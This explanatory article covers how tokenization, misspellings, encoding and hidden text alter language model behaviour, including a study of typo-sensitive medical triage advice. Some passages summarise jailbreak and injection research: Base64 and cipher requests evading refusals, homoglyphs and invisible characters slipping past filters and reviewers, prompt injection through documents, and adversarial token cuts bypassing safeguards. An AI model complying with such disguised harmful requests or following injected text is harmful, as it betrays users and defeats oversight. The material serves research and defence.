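# How spelling, language mixing, encoding and hidden text change what language models do

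## How a language model reads text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many tools that summarise documents, write code or answer patients' questions. The model receives only a sequence of numbers, which other software computes from the text's surface form, meaning its characters and layout. Making a typing error, adding a phrase in a second language, encoding the text or inserting an invisible character changes those numbers even when the meaning stays the same, and sometimes changes the model's answer too.

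Unusual spelling, mixed languages, encoded text and hidden text are often accidental, but people sometimes use them deliberately to get round a safeguard or to plant an instruction in a document that a model will process. The model processes accidental and deliberate cases in the same way, and the first part of that process is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From the screen to the model

When a patient's screen shows the sentence "Take the lower dose," the patient sees glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. The glyphs represent characters, which are abstract units such as letters, spaces and full stops. Each character has a number, called its code point, in Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* separates characters from glyphs and treats letters from different scripts as distinct characters even when they look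 the same. For example, the Latin "o" is number 111 and the Cyrillic "о" is number 1086, though they look identical in most fonts. A reader may also see one character where software has stored several code points, such as a letter and a separate accent.

Computers store code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual scheme on the web, uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters, which include the unaccented English letters, the digits, the space and the full stop. It uses two to four bytes for every other character. The sentence about the dose has 20 characters and takes 20 bytes. With the Cyrillic letter in "lower", it looks the same and still has 20 characters, but it takes 21 bytes.

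Next, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. A token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Here the tokenizer might produce five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Every token has its own number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training (4,096 per token in Llama 2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023). The model receives the vectors and not the spelling, so it has to learn about the letters inside a token indirectly.

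*Say Anything but This* (2026) gives an example of how little token numbers preserve of a word's spelling. In one vocabulary, "unbelievable" is token 66917. The same word can also be split into "un", "bel" and "ievable" (tokens 602, 8145 and 179086), in which case the model starts from three quite different vectors. The tokenizer normally produces the single token, so the split into three is called non-canonical, meaning valid but not the usual one.

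### Byte-pair encoding, with a vocabulary of four merges

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, originally a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* because translation systems of the time had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could do little with a word outside it.

The procedure starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word, written here as "·". It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The designer chooses only the number of merges. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare words stay split into several.

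Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a training text of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Several pairs tie as the most frequent, with two occurrences each, so the order of the merges is partly arbitrary. They first join "r" to the end mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to "r·". To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The table shows the result for "lower", which was not in the training text, and for a version of it with two letters swapped.

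| Merge | "lower" | "lwoer" |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | l, o, w, e, r, · | l, w, o, e, r, · |
| r + · | l, o, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| l + o | lo, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| lo + w | low, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| e + r· | low, er· | l, w, o, er· |

The correct spelling produces two tokens and the misspelling produces four, because the swap separates the pair that the second merge would join. The third merge uses the result of the second, so it can't apply either.

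Real vocabularies come from tens of thousands of merges or more, and a common word is usually one token. A misspelling can split it into several. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token. When two letters were swapped to make "develpoment", the tokenizer returned "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". When an "f" was added to make "develfopment", it returned "dev", the unrelated English word "elf", "op" and "ment".

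Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that randomly changing characters altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as randomly deleting whole words at the same rate. Part of this difference arises because changing any one character alters the whole word. If each character has a 10 percent chance of changing, about 41 percent of five-letter words are altered, whereas deletion at the same rate removes 10 percent of words. The rest arises because the tokenizer splits altered words into different tokens, an effect that varies between tokenizers. Across 18 language models, the outputs drifted in nearly the same way when words were deleted (a spread between models of 2.0 percent) and less uniformly when characters changed (4.8 percent).

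*TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that single-character errors tended to do more harm with tokenizers that keep whole words as tokens than with those that use smaller units. But disturbing the tokens does not necessarily remove the meaning. Tao and colleagues also found that removing a content word shifted the model's internal representation more than respelling one, even when both changes disturbed the tokens equally.

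### How the model recovers the word

People read "develpoment" easily, and models usually do too. A model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2-7B, and the early layers reassemble words from their pieces. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into two to five pieces and checked at each layer whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the vector of the whole word. At the best layer, this was true for more than 80 percent of the words, but only about 40 percent of words with a typing error. Counting a match at any layer raises the figures to 93 and 66 percent. The test is strict, and a model may still make some use of a word that fails it.

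Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the repair in more detail in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The feed-forward block, another part of the layer, then combines that signal with the last piece to form something close to the whole word. In the twelve models they examined, this happens within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers.

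The model does not always reassemble a split word. Llama 2-7B predicted much the same continuations for "advanced" cut into "ad" and "vanced" as for the intact word. When the word was cut into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Across 8,933 words, the model predicted the same next token as for the intact word 78 percent of the time for the fifth it reassembled best, and 24 percent of the time for the fifth it reassembled worst.

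It is unclear how much models use the surrounding sentence to recover a scrambled word, though it should also help, since few English words resemble "lwoer" and fit between "the" and "dose". In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of words given to Llama models of three sizes and blanked out more and more of the sentence around them. Recovery was nearly perfect with light scrambling and about half complete with full scrambling, but removing the context made almost no difference. Kaplan and colleagues also saw only slightly lower rates without context.

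Context may still be useful. The scrambled words had at least ten letters, and long words are rarely spelled like other words, so the models had little need for context to identify them. These models also process text from left to right, so words after the scrambled one cannot affect its vector, though they can still affect the final answer. Short words are easier to confuse, such as "form" and "from", which have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that such collisions are fairly rare in English and that BERT, an older model that uses context on both sides, could usually tell from the surrounding words which one was meant.

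Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give context a larger role in explaining how models handle typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", and inserted a random letter into the most important word of the definition. They tested each model only on items it had answered correctly without the typo. Accuracy fell to 86 percent for Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and to 95 percent for the version with 27 billion. Some units in the middle layers, where other research suggests models use wider context, responded strongly to the typos. Switching off the units most responsive to typos also hurt performance on clean text, so these units probably help process language in general rather than only correct spelling.

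A language model probably recognizes a misspelled word mainly from its letters and uses context to resolve any remaining ambiguity. Neither helps much when the error produces another valid text, as when "50 mg" becomes "500 mg", because there is no damaged word to repair.

These experiments used fairly small open models because researchers need access to the internal values. Larger models cope better with misspellings, but *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that misspellings still affected them, including models in the GPT-4 family. Newer tests are needed to show whether this holds for the best systems of 2026.

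### Three readers of the same input

Text sent to a language model can have three readers. One is the person who writes the message, or who checks a document before passing it on. Another is a safety classifier, a separate and often smaller model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. The third is the language model that produces the answer.

A person, a classifier and a language model may each get a different version of the same text. The person sees glyphs, the classifier gets tokens from its own tokenizer, perhaps after the characters are cleaned up, and the model gets tokens from a different tokenizer. If a Cyrillic "о" replaces the Latin "o" in "lower", the person sees the familiar word, a filter that searches for the exact string finds no match, and the model receives an unusual sequence of tokens from which it may or may not recover the word. An invisible character is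 not visible to the person but can still add tokens to the model's input. A coded message may look like a jumble to the person even when the model can decode it.

This matters for any safeguard that relies on one reader to protect another, because a human reviewer can check only what the screen displays and a classifier can block only what it recognises.

### Safety training and mismatched generalisation

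Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse harmful requests.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why a model that refuses a harmful request may answer the same request in an unusual form. They argued that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities, such as reading a code, that the examples of refusal never cover. The model can then understand a harmful request in such a form but does not refuse it. They called this mismatched generalisation. Their examples include ciphers, letters replaced by digits, synonyms and translation into another language.

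A comparison of two OpenAI models fits this idea. GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely understand requests written in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so this attack almost always failed. The more capable GPT-4 could follow such requests, so its added ability created a new weakness, and it answered some harmful requests that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it guards, because it cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

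It remains a hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. They also proposed a second cause, competing objectives, in which training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe. An instruction that rules out the usual wording of a refusal exploits this conflict. One attack can exploit both causes, so its success alone does not show which was responsible. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims empirical support from attacks that combine several techniques, but it can be especially hard to tell which cause made such attacks succeed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two-cause account as prominent and the actual reasons for failure as still poorly understood.

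The hypothesis predicts that an unusual form is most dangerous when the model can understand it but safety training has hardly covered it. A weaker model should be confused by some requests that a stronger one understands and complies with. Adding a form to safety training should improve refusals in that form, but might not in others. Reliable refusals in forms that safety training never included would be evidence against the hypothesis. It covers only refusals, so it doesn't explain why a model might give worse medical advice after a typing error. That may instead come from how the text is split into tokens and how the model recovers the intended word.

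### Who is attacking whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent. Wei and colleagues studied a user who can type into a chat window and retry after a refusal, but cannot inspect the model or change the operator's instructions.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that processes it for someone else follows the text as an instruction. The attacker is a third party with no authority to instruct the model, and the user is often the victim. Chat systems label the source of each stretch of text with role tags, but the labels do not reliably prevent these attacks.

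The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" have sometimes overlapped, and *Jailbroken* describes one jailbreak as a variant of prompt injection. The distinction is still useful because the defences differ. Safety training targets harmful requests, but an injected instruction can look harmless, such as a request to praise the document. Following it is then wrong only because of who wrote it.

### Average cases and worst cases

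Researchers measure sensitivity to surface form in two main ways, and the results are easy to confuse. One is the invariance test, which applies a change that should not matter and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its value depends on the change preserving the task. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, doubles letters or replaces them with neighbours on the keyboard. It adds these errors only to the wording of the problem in mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and only to the written description in program-completion tasks, since a misspelling in the code could break the program.

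An adversarial test searches for the variant on which the model does worst, so its results can differ greatly from those of an invariance test on the same model. Suppose every harmless rewording has a 5 percent chance of spoiling the answer to a question. An invariance test with one rewording per question will find 95 percent of the answers intact. An adversarial test that tries 20 rewordings of each question, and counts the question as failed if any of them spoils the answer, will find failures on about 64 percent of questions (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the rewordings fail independently. In practice they tend to fail together, which lowers the percentage.

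Attack success rates also depend on whether they count one method or any of several. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the best single method that Wei and colleagues tried worked on 84 percent of 32 harmful requests. The rate rose to 100 percent when a request counted as broken if any of 28 methods worked. The higher rate is the relevant one for a determined attacker with time to try every method. For a patient who mistypes one word, the average over ordinary errors is much closer to the real risk.

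## The same sentence cut into different tokens

A typo changes both a word's characters and its tokens, so researchers can't use typos to measure how much harm comes from the tokens alone. They can isolate the effect of the tokens by keeping the text the same but splitting it in a non-canonical way, which means differently from how the tokenizer normally would. For example, they can split "unbelievable" into three tokens instead of one. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and training normally uses only one of them.

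### Twenty benchmarks in English

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave recut text to the instruction-following versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The 20 benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading and school mathematics. In one condition, a program picked at random from all the cuts finer than the canonical one. In the other, every character became its own token.

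Qwen 2.5 did best of the three models, keeping 93.4 percent of its usual performance with random cuts and 90.8 percent with single characters. OLMo 2 kept only 73.1 and 62.0 percent, and Llama 3.1 was in between. The models that scored higher on normal text also lost less, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are less affected, though three models are weak evidence for that. Finer cuts generally did more harm than coarser ones.

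These percentages are slightly inflated because a model that guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, Llama 3.1 fell from 68.2 percent to 44.2 percent when it received the text as single characters. It kept 65 percent of its original score, but guessing would score about 25 percent, so the part of its score above guessing fell by more than half.

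The models' performance suffered less when they wrote out an answer than when they only picked a letter. They wrote in normal tokens even when the question was split into unusual ones, so Zheng and colleagues suspect that a longer answer gives a model some familiar text of its own to build on.

Splitting text into different tokens can also improve a model's performance. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks on which they expected the canonical tokens to hurt performance, and Llama 3.1 did better on all four with different tokens. When the text was split into single characters, the model's accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, and its accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6 to 82.9 percent.

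The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. A group's value then depends on the length of the number. The leading 849 stands for 849 ten-millions here, but it would stand for 849 millions in a nine-digit number. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, the way people write large numbers with commas. The last group is always the units and the one before it always the thousands. To add 4877278482, one can start with 913 + 482 and carry 1 into the thousands.

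Splitting text into single characters does not help with every spelling task. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, asks about the letters inside words, and all three models did worse on it with single characters. Llama 3.1 dropped from 68.0 to 52.7 percent. Splitting makes the letters visible, but it probably also makes the rest of the question harder to read.

### Why the answers stay fluent

The robustness comes from instruction training. Zheng and colleagues gave text split into single-character tokens to base models, which have only been pretrained, and got replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about 32 percent of the words in the replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction training, in which a model learns from pairs of instructions and responses.

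To find out which part of that stage matters, they trained a small Llama model several times, changing one feature each time. When a marker separated the instruction from the response, 79 percent of the words in the model's replies were on the list. Without any marker or template, 7 percent were. When they kept the marker but replaced the instructions with the first part of ordinary responses, 18 percent were. So the model seems to need both a clear boundary and training in answering a text instead of continuing it.

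Their explanation is that both kinds of model can interpret recut words but process them as misspellings. A base model continues text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-trained model has learned to reply in good English however the question is written.

Two further tests with Llama 3.1 support this. In the first, the base model correctly repeated a recut word 90.8 percent of the time, and the instruction-trained model 92.0 percent. In the second, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but cut in an unusual way. They scored 48.2 and 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This shows that the models can't tell an odd cut from a real error, which fits the explanation but doesn't quite prove it. It also means that a fluent reply is weak evidence that the question reached the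 model without errors or unusual cuts.

### Twenty-seven languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizers learn their vocabularies from text that contains a lot of English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages, including English. The table gives the average loss in both studies, relative to each model's score with canonical tokens.

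| Model | Languages tested | Loss with random cuts | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Both studies test Llama 3.1, and its losses are about twice as large in the second. The tasks also differ, so comparing languages within the second study gives better evidence than comparing results across the two. When text was split into very small tokens, Qwen3's accuracy on science questions stayed close to normal in English but fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

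Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. A tokenizer has a limited vocabulary to divide among many languages, so some get fewer whole-word tokens than others. Performance tended to drop more in languages with more fragmentation when the text was split into different tokens. The same pattern appeared within English, where questions with more tokens per word were less likely to still be answered correctly after the split changed. It was weaker within Italian and Basque. One plausible reason is that a model learns to rebuild words from the pieces it usually gets, and a heavily fragmented language requires more rebuilding even with the usual split. But such languages also tend to have less training text, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

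The relationship reverses when a tokenizer already cuts text almost into single characters, as Qwen3's does with Gujarati. A typical Gujarati sentence can be cut in only about 13 valid ways under Qwen3's tokenizer, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen3's accuracy on Gujarati science questions only from 54.3 to 52.8 percent, while Gemma's fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent. Qwen3 looks robust here mainly because the text could hardly be cut any finer. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

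Recutting a sentence usually produces more tokens, and the extra length alone might lower accuracy. So Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with cuts at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, with almost no change in English and a drop of 7.8 points in Hungarian. Their conclusion that the gap largely persists seems a bit strong, since unrestricted random cuts lowered each of the three models' accuracy by at least 6.5 points on this task. Cuts close to the canonical length also tend to move fewer boundaries, so the test shows that the placement of boundaries matters but not how much of the total loss it explains.

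Larger models did somewhat better. On mathematics problems, the loss with random cuts was 21.1 percent for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 16.2 percent for the version with 14 billion. Neither study tested models near the size of the leading systems of 2026.

When text is cut into tokens in unusual ways, safety training seems to carry over less well than understanding does, as mismatched generalisation would predict. *Adversarial Tokenization* by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), which Ghosh and Jyothi cite, found that some cuts of harmful English requests got past safeguards while the text stayed the same.

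### Who can supply the tokens

Someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't choose how the text is split into tokens. The interface accepts characters, and the provider's tokenizer turns them into the canonical sequence. A user can change the tokens only by changing the text. If they misspell a word, for example, the tokenizer produces the canonical sequence for the misspelled text.

Cutting a sentence into different tokens requires control of the step between the tokenizer and the model. People who run an open model on their own computer have this control, as do companies that operate a model for others. This requirement limits the direct security risk, because an attacker with a downloaded model can also retrain it or remove its safeguards in other ways.

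Unusual cuts can also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes change a tokenizer after training, for instance by removing rarely used tokens to save memory or adding tokens for a new language. Ghosh and Jyothi note that the adapted tokenizer may then cut familiar text in ways the model never saw in training. Users who type normally have no way of knowing this. After such a change, developers should retest the model in every language they support, because the damage could easily go unnoticed in English results.

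### Training on varied cuts

If a model is brittle because it has seen each text cut in only one way, training it on several cuts might help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words, in one run with only canonical tokens and in several others with randomly varied ones.

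After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly with canonical tokens, but its accuracy was 29.8 points lower with random cuts. After training on varied cuts, its accuracy with canonical tokens stayed about the same, and random cuts lowered it by almost nothing. Some versions did slightly better with random cuts. The method needs no extra computation when the model is in use, because the tokenizer then cuts text as usual.

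The method for drawing the random cuts made a difference. An existing method, Stochastok, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can't reach every valid cut. For example, it can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues developed a version that picks with equal probability from all cuts with a given number of extra splits.

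The more even sampling made the most difference in an adversarial test, where a program searched for a way of splitting the text into tokens that would make the model fail. Accuracy fell to 6.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6 percent after training with the more even sampling. An attacker could still make the model fail on many questions without changing a letter.

A larger Llama model also improved without extra training when it was shown ten solved examples cut into tokens in varied ways. Its accuracy on randomly cut questions about letters rose from 70.3 to about 82 percent. The gains on most other kinds of question were small.

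These results all come from small models and question answering, and the strongest come from a model trained and tested on the same kind of question. It is not yet known whether varied cuts would also make refusals more reliable.

Ghosh and Jyothi got a much weaker result when they tried the remedy in many languages. They fine-tuned Qwen3 on 1,116 science questions in English, using up to 30 versions of each. In the best case, accuracy with random cuts rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent across all the languages. But accuracy with canonical tokens also rose, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent, so the relative loss barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.6 percent. Training on 30 identical copies with canonical tokens was enough to raise accuracy on random cuts to 73.7 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the extra training, and the varied cuts mainly kept the gap from widening, though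 Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation.

The two results may differ because Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 questions, each cut ten ways, or because their model had much more robustness to regain. At least one large developer, DeepSeek, has used a mild form of the idea. According to Zheng and colleagues, it randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training its V3 model, though it published no experiment that isolates the effect.

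### Models that read bytes

The more radical remedy is to remove the subword vocabulary and have the model read the text's bytes directly. A byte model needs only 256 tokens and a few special symbols, and each text can be cut into tokens in only one way. Swapping two letters in "lower" changes the order of two bytes and leaves the other three unchanged. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found that a character-level model stayed robust to character errors even with the same training objective as the other models.

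The best controlled comparison shows a smaller advantage than this reasoning suggests. *TokSuite* trained 14 models with about 1 billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on questions with misspellings, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes. The byte model lost 22 percent of its accuracy on average, against a mean of 24 percent for all 14. On noisy English text it lost 14 percent against a mean of 15. Its advantage was much larger on English spelling and grammar errors, where it lost 4 percent against 11.

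The most robust model, with an average loss of 17 percent, used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with just 32,000 tokens learned from English text alone, though it was less accurate on clean text. The researchers suspect that the model was robust because TokenMonster cuts each word more consistently, for example with and without a space in front. Consistency might therefore matter more than the size of the pieces, but off-the-shelf tokenizers differ in too many ways to be sure.

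The byte model was also at a disadvantage because it trained on less text. All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte carries less text than a subword token, so the byte model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. A separate test with equal amounts of text suggested that the amount of training text affects accuracy on clean questions more than robustness.

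Other results are more favourable to byte models. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that byte models with 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters handled typing errors and changes in capitalisation better than conventional models did. This evidence comes from the models' own designers and covers only small models.

The main drawback of byte models is that their sequences are longer. A subword token often covers about four bytes, so a simple byte model has to process a sequence about four times as long. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small model estimates how hard the next byte is to predict. Patches are longer where bytes are easier to predict, and the large model runs once per patch instead of once per byte. The paper presents this as the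 first byte model to match subword models at scale, with up to 8 billion parameters. However, *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte models as consistently struggling to match subword models in training efficiency and performance.

Developers can also convert an existing model to work with bytes instead of training a new one from scratch. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, did this with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. They first trained small components to translate between bytes and the internal values the original model used, then trained the whole system together. The score on tests of character knowledge rose from 56.0 to 75.1 percent, but the mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 48.9 percent. Some of the gain came from spelling practice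 material they added to the training data, and they attribute most of the remaining losses to the continued training rather than the switch to bytes.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, without using patches, and the results were similar. It reports that the model kept most of its abilities and became better at operations on characters. But the model produced text more slowly and lost some of its knowledge about characters.

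A model that reads bytes may still keep the old token boundaries. Bolmo learned to place its patches where the original tokenizer would have cut the text, matching it more than 99 percent of the time in the first stage of training. It also keeps the vectors of the old subword tokens as an extra input. An unusual spelling could therefore still change how it groups the bytes of a word. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that byte models move tokenizer design elsewhere instead of eliminating it. Some of the inequality between languages may also remain, because UTF-8 uses fewer bytes for Latin letters than for most other scripts.

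According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all leading language models still used subword tokens as of December 2025. One reason is that even with patches, a byte model usually writes its answer one byte at a time, repeatedly loading its weights from memory. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested ways of producing several bytes at once in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They estimate that one method cuts this memory traffic by up to 77 percent with no loss of quality, and another by up to 92 percent with some loss. These savings are relative to the earlier byte model, so they don't show that writing in bytes is now as efficient as writing in subword tokens.

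## Typing errors in patients' messages

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has built GPT-4 into its software to help clinicians answer patients' messages. Patients write these messages in a hurry, while unwell or in a second language, so the messages contain typos, stray spaces and missing capitals. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether details like these change the medical advice language models give.

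### Four models and nine changes

The main test used two sets of messages. OncQA pairs GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients with a question from each patient, such as whether a new rash is a side effect of treatment. r/AskaDocs consists of health questions that people posted on Reddit. The researchers removed cases of conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, which left 61 cases in OncQA and 147 in r/AskaDocs.

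The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters. All date from 2023 or 2024.

A simple program made five of the nine changes. It inserted or replaced letters at 3 percent of positions, added one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5 percent of positions, put everything in lower case, put everything in upper case, or turned full stops into exclamation marks. The smaller Llama model made the other four by rewriting the message. It swapped the patient's gender, removed signs of gender, added hesitant phrases ("I think", "maybe") or added dramatic ones ("Oh god"). Neither method changed the lists of diagnoses and medicines in OncQA.

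Each model received the case and an instruction to answer as a physician, and replied in free text. The smaller Llama model then extracted the answers to three triage questions: whether the reply advised managing at home, whether it advised a visit, and whether it proposed a resource such as a laboratory test or a referral. The researchers checked these answers by hand.

The models ran with some randomness, so even an unaltered message could get different advice on a second run. To allow for this, the researchers collected three replies to each version and subtracted the rate at which advice changed between repeated runs on the original. They counted all changes of advice, those towards less care, and those towards less care that were wrong according to clinicians' answers. They had clinicians' answers for 80 percent of OncQA and 60 percent of r/AskaDocs.

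### How often the advice changed

The table gives the results for advice to self-manage at home, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages. The figures are percentage points above the rate for repeated runs.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to self-management | Wrongly changed to self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
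| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every figure is statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it.

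Typos changed the models' advice about as often as most other alterations did, but rarely towards self-management. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, about one of the seven percentage points was a change towards self-management and about six were changes towards more care. Still, typos made the models 1.9 points less likely to advise a visit, compared with 4.0 points for extra white space.

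Gourabathina and colleagues found that changes towards self-management increased by 1.0 to 6.5 points. Their range of 7 to 9 percent describes changes of advice in either direction, but the MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported it as the increase in self-management suggestions for all nine kinds of altered message. The researchers write that they meant to show that advice changes, and do not claim that a given alteration will reliably shift it in one direction.

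They repeated the test with randomness turned off and report that 24 percent of recommendations changed. But their table for this run also lists 24 percent for the original messages, so the result doesn't show how much the alterations contributed.

In a separate experiment, models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases from medical licensing questions and dermatology. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 percent, depending on whether the case was presented as a written description, a conversation of one or several turns, or a summary of a conversation. White space lowered it by 6.7 to 9.1 percent, and swapping the patient's gender by 7.4 to 7.7 percent. The similar losses are a bit odd, given how different the alterations are. Part of the loss may come from something the alterations share, such as an extra round of processing, and a second run on unaltered cases would show how much.

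In the triage experiment, by contrast, overall accuracy did not change, but wrong advice to stay at home became more common. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have missed this increase.

### Which changes should leave the advice alone

When a model changes its advice because a message was altered, this is a failure of invariance only if the alteration left the medical information intact. Changes to spelling, white space and letter case come closest to meeting this condition, since a rash needs the same response whether or not the patient used capitals.

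The test is imperfect even here, because the Reddit posts give ages, doses and dates in running text, where a random change can damage an important detail. The typos also differ from most human ones, since the program could put a capital in the middle of a word, as in "the pastV feWw days". Exclamation marks and upper case are slightly less clear cases, because they can convey distress.

Hesitant and dramatic language may carry clinical information. A patient who thinks they may have a rash gives weaker evidence than one who says they have one, and a doctor might reasonably ask more questions before recommending anything. Alarm can reflect severe symptoms or an anxious patient, and either could affect good advice. The 12.9-point figure for dramatic language, the largest in the table, may therefore include some reasonable changes in advice. But alarm is hardly a reason to recommend less care,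 and about half of those changes were towards self-management.

Swapping the patient's gender tests for bias more than for sensitivity to how a message is written. Many illnesses that affect both sexes are more common in one, so some differences in advice could be justified, although the researchers tried to exclude cases where gender should matter.

The clearest evidence that surface form alone causes harm comes from lower case and white space. Lower case is more worrying because so many people type that way. It increased changes towards self-management by 5.2 points, nearly as much as dramatic language did.

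### Women and men

After most alterations, the models changed their advice about visits more often for women than for men, and more often stopped recommending a visit that clinicians thought women needed. The pattern was less uniform for self-management advice, which varied more for men, even between repeated runs on the original messages. However, a larger share of women were wrongly told to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues reported about 7 percent more errors for female patients when messages contained extra white space. MIT News presented this figure as a general result, but it applies only to white space.

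The men and women in these datasets had different complaints. With about 200 cases, a gap could arise partly because more of the women had borderline complaints, where a small change to the message can change the advice. A stronger test would apply the same typos or spaces to a male and a female version of each case.

The researchers also removed signs of gender from the messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55 percent of the time, but advice still differed between patients guessed to be men and those guessed to be women. A model's guess may affect its advice, or the severity of the complaint may affect both the guess and the advice. In OncQA, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed to be female, which fits either explanation.

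### Comparisons with clinicians

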